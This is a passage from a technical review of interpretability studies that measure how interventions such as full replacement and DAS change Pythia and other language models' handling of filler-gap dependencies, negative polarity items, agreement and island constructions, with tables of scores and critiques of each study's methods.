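| 410M | 0.67 / 3.58 | 0.89 / 6.34 | 0.97 / 5.09 | 0.50 / 0.33 |
| 1B | 0.81 / 3.93 | 0.89 / 6.22 | 0.94 / 4.91 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| 1.4B | 0.80 / 4.34 | 0.90 / 6.14 | 0.99 / 5.11 | 0.53 / 0.43 |
| 2.8B | 0.86 / 4.52 | 0.94 / 7.42 | 0.97 / 5.92 | 0.54 / 1.00 |
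| 6.9B | 0.96 / 5.31 | 0.95 / 6.69 | 0.99 / 4.56 | 0.52 / 0.32 |

The pseudo-cleft and the gap in a prepositional phrase become easier to change in larger models, which have learned them better. In the 14M model, replacing the whole activation hardly affects the prediction, because the model hardly distinguishes the two sentences. For both constructions, the effect of intervening grows most between 160M and 410M. It then roughly levels off for the gap in a prepositional phrase but keeps growing for the pseudo-cleft up to the largest model tested.

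As models get larger, the effect of full replacement can grow before accuracy does. At 410M, full replacement multiplies the odds in the pseudo-cleft by about 36, although the model picks the right word only two thirds of the time. The model responds to the difference between "did" and "ate", but often too weakly to reverse its preference. In the longer "who was" garden path, accuracy never exceeds 0.63 at any size, but the full-replacement score rises from 1.80 at 14M to 4.83 at 1B and is still 4.00 at 6.9B.

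Number agreement can be changed even in the 14M model, where full replacement multiplies the odds by about 27, compared with about 96 in the 6.9B model. The short subordination task ("While the/The lawyers lost the plans") has the highest score of any task in the 14M model, 4.38. Its score dips to 3.32 at 160M and reaches 5.42 at 6.9B. Frequency may explain part of this, since verb agreement is very common in English and pseudo-clefts are rare. Kumon and Yanaka found that frequent filler-gap constructions emerged earlier in training, but neither they nor Arora and colleagues tested whether frequency also determines how large a model must be before a construction can be changed.

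The deepest filler-gap dependency stays near the bottom of the ranking at every model size. Its highest score is 1.00, in the 2.8B model, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of 2.7, and its accuracy never exceeds 0.54. The score for the version with three levels of embedding rises from 0.53 to 1.88 at 2.8B, then falls to 1.33. The scores grow somewhat, but too little and too irregularly to show that the models are learning the construction.

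A construction can also move toward the hard end of the ranking without becoming harder to change. The simple object gap ("I know that/what the uncle grabbed") is the third easiest task in the 14M model, with a score of 2.54. In the 6.9B model its score rises to 3.39, but it is the seventh hardest task because many other tasks' scores rose more.

Small differences between neighbouring model sizes deserve little weight, because each score comes from 100 test examples and a single trained model, and Arora and colleagues report no error margins. Between 2.8B and 6.9B, the score for number agreement falls from 5.92 to 4.56, a factor of about four in the odds, but accuracy rises slightly, so the larger model is evidently no worse at agreement.

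### The hardest task at each size

With full replacement, the longer pseudo-cleft is the hardest task in the three smallest models, and the gap under four levels of embedding is the hardest in the other six. From 410M upwards, the three hardest tasks, starting with the hardest, are always four levels of embedding, three levels of embedding, and the longer garden path with a changed verb.

With DAS, that garden path comes last in every model except the smallest, where gender agreement comes last (0.32). The hardest construction therefore differs between the two methods at every size, not only at 6.9B.

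DAS scores also obscure much of what the models learn as their size increases. In the 14M model, accuracy on the "ever/never" task with a subject relative clause is 0.38, worse than guessing, and full replacement scores 0.10. But DAS scores 5.50, which makes the task the model's seventh easiest. From the DAS scores alone, a reader would conclude that the smallest model already had a strong, easily changed representation of this construction.

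### Average effects and selectivity

The next table shows averages over all 29 tasks. Selectivity is again the effect on the real next words minus the effect on "dog" and "give".

| Model | Accuracy | Full replacement | DAS | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.62 | 1.40 | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 31M | 0.74 | 2.44 | 5.82 | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| 70M | 0.77 | 2.81 | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
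| 160M | 0.82 | 3.17 | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 410M | 0.86 | 4.16 | 10.24 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1B | 0.86 | 4.23 | 10.74 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 1.4B | 0.88 | 4.11 | 9.58 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| 2.8B | 0.88 | 4.38 | 8.88 | 2.57 | 4.15 |
| 6.9B | 0.89 | 4.20 | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

The full-replacement average triples between 14M and 410M and then stays between 4.11 and 4.38, although the number of parameters grows almost seventeenfold.

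The average raw DAS score peaks at 1B (10.74), then falls and partly recovers in larger models. The fall and recovery come almost entirely from eight tasks in which one sentence of each pair has words or a comma that the other lacks. These are the four subordination tasks and the four garden-path tasks whose cue is "who was" or a comma. Their average score is 17.1 at 1B, 10.1 at 2.8B and 14.2 at 6.9B, while the average for the other 21 tasks is nearly constant (8.3, 8.4 and 8.3).

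Numerical precision may also affect the results. Arora and colleagues ran models up to 410M in 32-bit precision and those above 1B in a 16-bit format. The 1B model, where DAS peaks, is the only one they ran in bfloat16, a different 16-bit format that stores numbers less precisely.

DAS selectivity peaks earlier, at 3.96 in the 410M model, and falls to 2.48 at 6.9B. The raw score drops by only 0.3 over the same range, so most of the decline comes from a growing effect on the arbitrary words. These scores imply an average shift in "dog" and "give" of at least 2.1 in the 14M model, 6.3 in the 410M model and 7.5 in the 6.9B model. From 1.4B upwards, DAS is less selective than even difference in means.

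Probe selectivity falls less, from 4.24 in the 1B model to 3.79 in the 6.9B model. Some of that drop could be due to the probe's settings, which the researchers tuned only on the three smallest models and extrapolated to the rest. But difference in means has no such settings, and its selectivity also fell, from 3.31 in the 2.8B model to 2.85 in the 6.9B model.

### Could a wider residual stream explain the falling selectivity?

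Larger Pythia models generally have a wider residual stream, with 128 numbers at each word in the 14M model and 4,096 in the 6.9B model. A DAS direction has one adjustable number for each of these, while the training set stays at 400 examples. Training may therefore have more ways to turn the difference between "No" and "The" into a preference for any word. CausalGym was not designed to test this conjecture.

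The comparison between the 2.8B and 6.9B models comes closest to testing the conjecture, since Kumon and Yanaka describe width as the only architectural difference between them. The minimum shift in the arbitrary words rises from 6.3 to 7.5, as the conjecture predicts. But between 1B and 2.8B it falls from 7.4 to 6.3, even though the vectors become wider. This does not refute the conjecture, because those two models also differ in depth and numerical format, but width cannot be the whole explanation.

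Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula gives another reason for doubt. For arbitrary words, the difference between the sentences (Δ) should be almost perpendicular to the direction that affects the prediction (w). The best single direction then has an effect of about

½ × (length of w) × (length of Δ)

This expression does not depend on the number of dimensions, and two are enough. Two random directions are already nearly perpendicular with 128 dimensions, where the typical cosine of the angle between them is about 0.09. With 4,096 dimensions it falls to about 0.016. On this account, larger models would be more susceptible because their activations differ more or their predictions respond more steeply, not because their vectors are wider. The formula holds only for small changes and assumes that training finds the best direction. A direct test would be to confine DAS to a random subspace of one model's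 activation space, vary the subspace's size, and check whether selectivity changes.

### Larger and newer models

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* reports qualitatively similar DAS results for Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. This is consistent with CausalGym, where the ranking of constructions changes mostly among smaller models.

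Kumon and Yanaka applied full replacement to Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B and to Gemma 3 1B and 12B. Models with more layers processed filler-gap dependencies relatively earlier. Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. Gemma 3 1B is similar in size to Pythia 1B but has 26 layers instead of 16, and its scores rose earlier. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which have the same number of layers, showed similar patterns. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that width does not affect how the models process these dependencies. Their comparison used full replacement, so it does not show whether width gives DAS more freedom.

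The order of constructions may also depend on the model family. In Gemma 3, relative clauses ("The customer who/and the lady sounded like") scored higher than the other filler-gap constructions, a difference that Kumon and Yanaka do not report for Pythia.

No one appears to have published a ranking of all 29 CausalGym tasks for a model larger than Pythia-6.9B, not even Pythia-12B, or for a newer model family. Boguraev and colleagues used newer models, but they analyzed how size affects transfer between languages, not which English constructions are hardest to change. It is therefore unknown whether a more capable model would learn the dependency with four levels of embedding and move it up the ranking, as happened with the longer pseudo-cleft.

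## Where in the sentence and the network the feature can be changed

Each overall CausalGym score summarizes log odds ratios for every combination of word and layer. An intervention has no effect at many of these places, even on a construction that the model handles perfectly. An experimenter who tries only one word at one layer can therefore wrongly conclude that a construction resists change when the place was badly chosen.

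### Too early or too late

Arora and colleagues follow the negation in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", where the next word should be "any". In the partner sentence, "The" replaces "No" and the next word is "some". Pythia predicts the next word from the vector at the last word, "landed", so attention heads have to carry the information about "No" there from the start of the sentence.

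Imagine a model with four layers, in which a head in layer 2 copies the negation from "No" to "has" and a head in layer 4 copies it from "has" to "landed". Replacing the whole vector at one word would then have these results:

| Replacement | At "No" | At "has" | At "landed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | works | too early | too early |
| After layer 2 | too late | works | too early |
| After layer 3 | too late | works | too early |
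| After layer 4 | too late | too late | works |

After layer 1, the vector at "has" contains no information about the first word in either sentence, so a swap there transfers nothing about that word. After layer 2, the vector at "No" still contains the negation, and a probe could detect the negation there in every later layer. But no later head reads from that vector, so changing it makes no difference.

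Interventions at some words and layers have no effect, whatever the construction. Pythia reads from left to right, so words before the first difference have the same vectors in both sentences, and swapping them changes nothing. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* therefore trains interventions only from the filler onwards. Before the first layer, shared words after the difference also have the same vectors, because each vector still encodes only its own token. After the last layer, only the last word's vector affects the prediction. In the layers between, the feature has to move from the word that differs to the last word, and constructions differ in when it moves and through which words.

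### Two routes through Pythia-1B

Arora and colleagues measured the effect at every layer and sentence region of Pythia-1B. In the sentence about the athlete, the place where an intervention works moves as follows:

1. The negation starts at "No".
2. In the early layers it reaches "that".
3. In the middle layers it reaches the auxiliary verb, "has".
4. In the later layers it reaches the main verb, "landed", where the model uses it to predict "any".

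In the intermediate layers, several words have an effect at the same time, which lowers the overall score for this task.

These measurements show where the feature is available, but not where each word got it from. "Has" may have received the negation from "that" or directly from "No". To find out, an experimenter would have to change only what "has" receives from "that".

In the other route, the gap is in a prepositional phrase. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is complete after "of", but if "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs another word, such as "him". The model has to carry information about the filler across nine words, from "who" to the final "of". Interventions have an effect at "who", at the "the" after it, at the main verb "forged" and at "of".

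Some of these stops would be hard to guess from grammar. The article in "the uncle" has no special connection with the gap, and "that" in the sentence about the athlete introduces a relative clause that doesn't indicate whether anyone has landed. A researcher who intervened only on the grammatically important words would miss both.

The maps come partly from DAS, but the linear probe, which does not use the model's output, gave largely the same results for which words mattered. The routes are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of how DAS trains its directions.

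### How the routes form during training

Arora and colleagues repeated the measurements on earlier checkpoints of the same model. The table shows the words at which interventions had an effect as the two routes formed.

| Training step | "Any" after a negated subject | Gap in a prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | "No" in all layers but the last; "landed" | No route yet |
| 2,000 | "No" in early layers; "has" in middle layers; "landed" | "who", "the" and "of" |
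| 3,000 | "that" joins the route | Same words |
| After 10,000 | Same words | "forged" joins the route |

Arora and colleagues call the earliest location in the left-hand route "the NPI", but the NPI is "any", which is not part of the opening, so they must mean the position of "No" or "The".

In both constructions, the model first learns to move the information directly from the word that differs to the end of the sentence. Later in training, it adds intermediate positions to this path, which changes where an intervention can succeed. At step 1,000, replacing the vector at "No" works even in the twelfth of the sixteen layers, because the negation can still move from there to the last word. By step 2,000, the model can still process the construction, but the same intervention no longer works because the negation leaves "No" in an earlier layer.

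Researchers who compare checkpoints by intervening at one fixed place might conclude that negation became harder to change during training, when only the place where it can be changed had moved.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns both routes in discrete stages, not gradually. But the changes they describe for "any" are a thousand training steps apart, so a stop that took several hundred steps to develop would also look sudden. Kumon and Yanaka found that effects in filler-gap constructions rose steadily over training. The two findings are compatible, because a new stop can appear quickly and the effect of intervening there can then keep growing.

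### The attention heads that filler-gap constructions share

Kumon and Yanaka applied full replacement to each of Pythia-1B's 128 attention heads separately to find which ones move the information about a filler. Heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out across the filler-gap constructions. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero, so 7.5 is the sixth head in the eighth layer.

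Together with the results for MLP blocks and the residual stream, this finding suggests how the model comes to predict a full stop after "The man knows who the teacher liked". In the early layers, MLP blocks process the vector at "who" and, in Kumon and Yanaka's interpretation, encode the word's grammatical role. In the middle layers, the three heads carry this information to "liked". Replacing the residual stream at "liked" begins to have a large effect around layer 7, which matches the position of the heads. MLP blocks in the later layers then turn the information into a prediction.

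The pattern of effects was different in the control sentences about capitals, where information travels a similar distance, so the heads do more than carry whatever information is useful to the end of a sentence. The same three heads also scored high on the 20 embedded questions from real text.

The shared heads do not prove that the model treats all filler-gap dependencies alike. All seven constructions place the gap after a verb or a short phrase such as "sounded like", and the words between filler and gap follow nearly the same order. None has several levels of embedding, which make one filler-gap dependency the hardest CausalGym task to change with full replacement. Steering experiments that amplify the same heads provide some evidence on longer dependencies.

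Filler-gap constructions share heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 only in Pythia-1B. In the larger Pythia models and in Gemma 3, they share different heads, so an experimenter has to locate these heads again in each new model.

### Frequency and the speed of learning

In Kumon and Yanaka's experiments, residual-stream scores approached their final level sooner for embedded questions than for the much rarer pseudo-clefts. Attention-head scores rose faster than residual-stream scores but showed the same difference between constructions. Both constructions end up relying on the same heads, so a rare construction may take longer to reach the shared mechanism.

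Kumon and Yanaka also found that scores rose faster in the earlier layers than in the later ones, and they suggest that the model builds the mechanism from the bottom up. But if two sentences differ only in "who" and "that", replacing the differing word before the first layer has the same effect as replacing the last word after the final layer. Any real difference in speed must therefore come from the layers in between.

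Other work supports the link with frequency, though not through interventions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Ozaki and colleagues that tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. The networks' performance on a filler-gap construction correlated strongly with its frequency. A rare construction should therefore be harder to change until the model has learned it.

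Desai and Nair studied a small model trained on about 100 million words of text, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They compared ordinary questions ("What did the student read?") with topicalization ("The student, the teacher liked"), which is rare in speech to children. Their results suggest that a mechanism shared by both constructions can develop from this amount of text, but depends on the particular words and construction. The model also needed far more input than children, who are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months.

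None of these comparisons isolates frequency. Pseudo-clefts, for example, also place the gap inside the subject of the sentence, so the model has to predict a main verb after the gap instead of a full stop. A controlled test would train otherwise identical models on texts that contain one construction more or less often and check when interventions begin to work.

### Why negative polarity items show no common pattern

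Kumon and Yanaka found no set of attention heads that the model uses in all eight contexts for negative polarity items (NPIs). After "No", some attention outputs contribute in earlier layers than they do in other contexts, so the information reaches the last word in an earlier layer. In conditionals ("if") and superlatives ("the fastest"), the attention outputs and MLP blocks with the largest effect at the last word also differ from those in other contexts.

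They suggest this may be because NPI licensing combines sentence structure with meaning in a way that varies from one context to another. A filler always signals a gap, whereas "no", "if" and "fastest" all permit "any" but mean very different things.

This conflicts with an earlier proposal by Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), who argued in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* that language models rely on one general property, downward monotonicity. Downward monotonicity, also called downward entailment, means that a statement about a class also holds for any part of it.

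They trained LSTMs with two layers on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and tested them on nine kinds of NPI context. Their main experiments proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a linear classifier on the network's state just before the NPI, to distinguish downward monotone contexts from matching contexts that do not license NPIs. They left one kind of context out of the training and tested the classifier on it.
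2. They compared a classifier's weights with the weights that the network uses to predict each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. They ranked the words by similarity and took the median rank of 11 NPIs. A rank near 1 means that the classifier and the network's predictions of NPIs depend on the same information, and a rank near 25,000 is what chance would produce.
3. They trained new networks on text from which they had removed the NPIs in one kind of context, and checked whether these networks still gave NPIs a higher probability there than in the matching context.

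| Context | Accuracy of classifier on the omitted context | Median rank of NPIs | NPI accuracy, full text / filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative determiner ("no") | 0.97 | 16 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| "Only" | 0.94 | 449 | 0.84 / 0.74 |
| Adverb ("rarely") | 0.93 | 14 | 0.88 / 0.81 |
| Embedded question | 0.93 | 82 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Sentence negation ("not") | 0.91 | 28 | 0.82 / 0.69 |
| Conditional | 0.81 | 1,121 | 0.80 / 0.65 |
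| Simple question | 0.80 | 14,124 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| Quantifier ("every") | 0.78 | 206 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Superlative | 0.66 | 1,248 | 0.76 / 0.72 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each context to get the ranks. A single classifier trained on all nine contexts gave a median rank of 9, which was lower than the median rank from any of the separate classifiers.

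The filtered training texts provide the best evidence for a general property. A network whose training text never had an NPI after a word such as "no" still preferred NPIs there 89% of the time, so it must have generalised from other contexts. In another experiment, the researchers removed every sentence with an NPI from the training text. A classifier trained on all contexts could still tell the two kinds of context apart with 0.95 accuracy, so the networks had not just learned to mark places where NPIs tend to occur.

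But the classifier carried over poorly to superlatives, and the information it used had little to do with how the network predicted NPIs in simple questions. Filtering lowered accuracy on conditionals by 15 percentage points, so the networks also relied on having seen particular combinations of words. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the networks learned which inferences are valid or some other property that the contexts share. Questions make the second possibility more plausible, because they do not fit the usual definition of downward monotone, although the researchers counted them as such.

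The two studies also measure different things. Jumelet and colleagues examined the network's state just before the NPI, after the information has arrived, while Kumon and Yanaka examined the components that bring it there. Different heads in a transformer could deliver the same kind of signal to the last word, in which case both studies would be right. An LSTM has no attention heads and passes everything along in its running state, so it has fewer ways to treat each context differently.

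Kumon and Yanaka's results are thus good evidence against a single set of heads for NPI licensing, but weaker evidence against a common representation at the last word. An experimenter could test for one by training a direction at that word on some NPI contexts and using it to intervene in another.

The NPI test sentences may also make the mechanisms look more varied than they are. The last word comes three words after the licensing word in "Has the actor sold" but five words after it in "These are all of the students who showed". "Only the boys have" ends in an auxiliary, while most of the others end in a main verb. The filler-gap sentences are much more uniform, so some of the contrast between the two families could come from sentence form. Kumon and Yanaka explain the contrast in terms of syntax and meaning, but this remains untested because they did not vary syntax and meaning separately.

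The words that license negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "ever" do not share attention heads, so an experimenter who finds the right head for "No" cannot expect it to work for "if". This does not make NPIs hard to change in general. In Pythia-6.9B, an "ever/never" task has the highest full-replacement score of all 29 CausalGym tasks.

### Agreement

In Pythia-1B, information about the subject's number reaches the last word of the opening in a later layer than information about a filler does. In phrases such as "The key to the cabinet", the head that Yao and colleagues identified brings most of the number information to the last word in a late layer, whereas the filler-gap heads are in the middle layers. If an experimenter made the swap only at the last word, just after the middle of the network, it would transfer much of the information about a filler but probably little about the subject's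 number. Agreement would then wrongly appear harder to change.

Different types of agreement may also share parts of the network. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They define a unit as one number in the residual stream at one layer. For each phenomenon, they compared the size of every unit's activation at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and selected the 1% of units with the clearest difference. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, they selected 870 of 87,040 units per phenomenon.

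They then measured how many units the phenomena had in common. Two random selections of this size would share about 1% of their units.

| Type of agreement | Average overlap between phenomena of this type |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this book") | 68.91% |
| Subject and verb | 40.29% |
| Reflexive or other pronoun and its antecedent | 23.10% |

Phenomena from different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while an agreement phenomenon and one that did not involve agreement shared 6% to 8%. This suggests that the models have some units for agreement in general. But the agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that reacted when the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another word and left the grammar intact. That is not far below the overlap between different types of agreement, so some of the shared units may react to unexpected words of any kind.

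Kryvosheieva and colleagues set each phenomenon's units to zero and tested the models on new sentence pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed the same number of random units. This is causal evidence that the units matter for their own phenomenon, although the effect varied greatly between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek. Kumon and Yanaka are therefore only partly correct to criticise the study for not verifying that the units affect the model's behaviour.

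The evidence that different types of agreement use the same units is only correlational, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test whether the shared units are the ones each type of agreement depends on. A direct test would set to zero only the units shared by subject-verb and pronoun agreement, then measure how much the model's performance on each declines.

Even that would not show how easily an intervention can change agreement, because setting units to zero can make a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" but does not turn a singular subject into a plural one. The selection method also compares sentences after the error has appeared, so some of the units may respond to a wrong verb without helping to carry the subject's number to where the model chooses the verb.

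## Testing whether an intervention carries over to new words, constructions and languages

A trained direction may capture a grammatical feature, or only another pattern that occurs with that feature in the training sentences. Testing on CausalGym cannot distinguish these cases, because its training and evaluation sentences are built from the same template slots. A direction that captures the feature should also work on sentences with other words, and perhaps on related constructions and in other languages.

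### New words in a new template

Kumon and Yanaka tested this for DAS in Pythia-1B. They trained each direction on six of their seven filler-gap constructions and tested it on the seventh. They ran both DAS and full replacement on the familiar test set and on the one with a new template and vocabulary.

Full replacement gave consistent scores across the two sets, but the DAS directions failed on the new sentences. The scores are published as heat maps without numbers, so the exact size of the drop is unknown. The directions failed throughout the filler-gap constructions, and changing the learning rate or training length made little difference. DAS scores for single attention heads also fell on the new sentences.

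Full replacement kept its effect on the new sentences, so the drop can't be explained by the model handling them badly. The feature was still there to change, but the trained direction no longer changed it. The new construction can't explain the drop either, because each direction was tested on an unfamiliar construction in both test sets. The cause must be the new words, the new template or both. Kumon and Yanaka changed the two together, so their experiment does not separate their effects.

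Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula for small changes shows how a direction can fail in this way. Suppose the prediction depends only on the first of two coordinates, w = (1, 0). In the training sentences, the source and base activations differ by Δ = (1, 1), where the second difference is specific to the words used. Full replacement has an effect of 1. The best single direction is about (0.92, 0.38), with an effect of 0.92 × 1.31 ≈ 1.21. With new words, the second difference might be reversed, so that Δ = (1, −1). Full replacement still has an effect of 1, but the trained direction's effect falls to 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50, because the word-specific difference that increased it in training now reduces it.

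This weakens any ranking of constructions based on DAS. CausalGym's DAS scores measure how far a trained intervention can shift a prediction within one template, and nobody knows how much of each score would remain outside it. The ranking could change, because there is no reason to expect every construction to lose the same share of its score. Subtracting the effect on "dog" and "give" doesn't solve the problem, since that control uses the same openings. Probes and difference in means could also fit accidental features of a template, though Kumon and Yanaka did not test these methods. Full replacement isn't fitted to any data, so its ranking is safer on this point.

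### From one filler-gap construction to another

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald asked in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* whether a direction trained on questions, for example, can create a gap in a cleft. They used seven constructions, which Kumon and Yanaka reused. Each construction had versions with a person as the filler ("I know who the man liked") and versions with a thing ("I know what the man built").

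Two controls guarded against false success. One was number agreement in "The boy/boys that the man liked", which links words over a similar distance but has no dependency between "boy" or "boys" and a gap at the end. The other contrasted verbs that take an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran". The next word is "him" or a full stop, as in a filler-gap pair, but for a reason unrelated to fillers.

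When the researchers left one construction out of training, the resulting directions still worked on it. At every word from the filler to the verb, the effect was significantly larger than on either control. The next table shows how much the omission reduced the effect in Pythia-1.4B. Its values are derived from the researchers' reported regression coefficients, and each is the highest log odds ratio across the layers.

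| Test sentences | At the filler | At "the" | At the noun | At the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same kind of filler | 4.04 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 11.55 |
| Construction omitted, same kind of filler | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 10.83 |
| Construction in training, other kind of filler | 1.16 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 7.09 |
| Construction omitted, other kind of filler | 0.54 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

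"Kind of filler" means a person or a thing. At the verb, moving from people to things within a familiar construction lowers the score by 4.46, dividing the odds by about 86. Moving to an omitted construction lowers it by only 0.72, and the overall effect of omission there is not statistically significant. English forms these gaps the same way for people and things, so a purely grammatical direction should not be so sensitive to the difference. The 2.8B and 6.9B models show the same sensitivity at the verb.

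Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald compare this to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if its words recur. A less interesting possibility is that the change from people to things also changes the next word from "him" to "it", and a direction trained to make "him" less likely may have less effect on "it". This would matter most at the verb, the last word before the prediction. Kumon and Yanaka instead object that some of the next words stay the same, so the test isn't strictly on new material. Both points are fair, and they leave it unclear how much of the effect at the verb concerns gaps in general.

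#### Which constructions transfer well

Embedded questions and relative clauses gained least from directions trained on the other constructions. To find out why, the researchers trained on one construction at a time and tested on all the others. They treated the results as a network, with an arrow from construction A to B if the direction from A had a large enough effect on B relative to its effect on A. They then counted the arrows at many thresholds to see which constructions were good sources of directions (many outgoing arrows) and which were good targets (many incoming arrows).

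Pseudo-clefts were an especially good target. Rare constructions were generally better targets than frequent ones, and frequent constructions were slightly better sources. The researchers suggest that frequent constructions occur often enough for a model to develop a robust way of processing each one, and that the model uses what it learned from them to process rare constructions.

Two constructions don't fit this account. Relative clauses are the most frequent construction but a poor source, and topicalization is rare but a poor target. The researchers explain both exceptions by grammatical similarity, which they assessed by comparing four properties. The table gives each construction's count in a collection of 16,622 English sentences and three of the properties. The fourth is subject-auxiliary inversion, which only main-clause questions have.

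| Construction | Count | Filler | Embedded under | Fronted for emphasis or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | 504 | "who", "which" | Noun phrase | No |
| Embedded question | 308 | "who", "what" | Verb phrase | No |
| Main-clause question | 82 | "who", "what" | Nothing | No |
| Cleft | 20 | None overt | Verb phrase | Yes |
| Pseudo-cleft | 6 | "who", "what" | Nothing | Yes |
| Topicalization | 6 | Full phrase | Nothing | Yes |

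Kumon and Yanaka report that embedded questions are about 15 times as frequent as pseudo-clefts, but the correct ratio from these counts is 51. The figure of 15 is the ratio of embedded questions to ordinary clefts.

In Pythia-1.4B, a direction taken from one construction worked better on another when the two shared a property. Sharing a type of filler helped at the filler and at the following "the". Sharing a context (what the construction is embedded under) helped at every word, and did so in the two larger models as well. Topicalization is the only construction whose filler is a full phrase, and relative clauses are the only one embedded under a noun phrase, which would explain why both differ from the other constructions.

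With so few constructions, though, the causes are hard to separate. The three rarest constructions are also the only three that front a phrase for emphasis or topic, so the effects of frequency and fronting can't be distinguished. Embedded questions and clefts share a context, but they also share the full stop as their next word. A construction may also be a good target simply because its next word is easy to shift by any means. Pseudo-clefts respond to many directions, which shows that they are easy to change but not that the model processes them with mechanisms borrowed from other constructions.

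#### Across a clause boundary

The longer sentences put a second clause between filler and gap, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions trained on one-clause sentences had clear effects at "who", "the" and "nurse", which is unsurprising because a one-clause sentence could begin with the same words. The effect dropped at "said", stayed weak at the next few words and recovered at "liked", where the gap is. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald conclude that the mechanism transfers only weakly from one clause to two.

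A direction trained on short dependencies could therefore fail on longer ones even in a model that handles both. They tested dependencies across at most two clauses, so this remains untested for the deeply embedded dependencies at the bottom of CausalGym's full-replacement ranking.

### Models trained on child-scale data

Pythia was trained on far more text than any person hears. Desai and Nair repeated the transfer experiment on their child-scale model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 Small. They tested 19 checkpoints between 1 million and 100 million tokens, and ran every experiment at least six times with different random seeds.

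DAS directions had almost no effect after 1 million tokens, with an average score of about 0.8. The score was around 3 after 10 million tokens and exceeded 8 only after about 50 million. At 100 million, the averages were:

| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Each direction works best on the construction it was trained on but also works on the other. The direction trained on topicalization has 74% as much effect on questions as the direction trained on questions. The direction trained on questions has 63% as much effect on topicalization as the direction trained on topicalization.

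Desai and Nair had predicted the reverse, because questions are far more frequent. They suggest that the model may develop a more specific representation for questions but have to rely on a more general one for topicalization. The difference may not last with more training. They also tested later checkpoints, after the model had been trained on the same text up to ten times. In their discussion they write that the two directions then transfer about equally well, but in a caption they write that the difference persists and slightly grows.

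As in the Pythia experiment, transfer was stronger, by 0.67 on average, when both sets of sentences had the same kind of filler. Punctuation may again contribute to this difference. A question ends in a question mark and topicalization in a full stop, so a direction trained on one has to raise the probability of a different next token in the other. Desai and Nair acknowledge this possible confound.

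They interpret the slow growth as evidence that children need biases specific to language, since 10 million tokens is roughly the input of a child between two and five, who already understands such sentences. As in Pythia, the constructions became easier to change during training. The score alone doesn't show how much of this growth reflects knowledge of the construction and how much reflects better-trained models being easier to change with DAS.

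### Islands, where the filler cannot leave

Grammar allows the gap in the constructions discussed so far, but normally not in islands, such as coordinated verb phrases. "She hates art and loves music" is fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, although its meaning is clear. Yet most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which has a gap in the same place.

*Causal Drawbridges* examines why models treat these sentences differently. Boguraev and Mahowald started from 46 coordinated verb phrases that Fergus and colleagues had used in questions, each rated for acceptability by about 20 people on a scale from 1 to 7. They turned 33 of these into pairs such as "I saw what/that she went back and got". The next token is a full stop in the "what" version and "the" in the "that" version.

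They first measured how strongly each model links "what" to a gap, using probabilities alone. With the two openings abbreviated to their distinguishing word, the measure is

ln( p(the | that)/p(. | that) × p(. | what)/p(the | what) )

Across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, this measure's correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The models therefore roughly reproduce how human ratings vary across coordinated phrases.

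Boguraev and Mahowald then trained DAS directions in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B on simple embedded questions such as "I saw what/that she got" and tested them on the coordinated sentences. The more strongly a model linked "what" to a gap in a given coordinated phrase, the larger the direction's effect. They conclude that the models also use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism in these sentences, and that islands block it to varying degrees.

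This correlation is partly built in, because the formula above is the total effect, the difference between the model's predictions for the two sentences. Any intervention that transferred a steady share of that difference would correlate with it. The correlation is still some evidence that the direction does more than favour the full stop, since a direction that did only that would have about the same effect in every sentence. The word order also supports the idea of blocking. The vector at "what" cannot depend on whether "looked down and saw" or "hates art and loves" follows, so the information about the filler is present in both cases, and the later words must determine how much it affects the prediction.

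In another experiment, the researchers trained directions to turn an unacceptable sentence into an acceptable one. The base sentence had a phrase such as "baked cookies and won", and the source sentence had one such as "looked down and saw". They trained only this change, not the reverse, because the unacceptable opening has no grammatical next word to use as a target. The directions worked well on phrases outside the training set. Activations along them also followed the models' gradation for phrases of intermediate acceptability.

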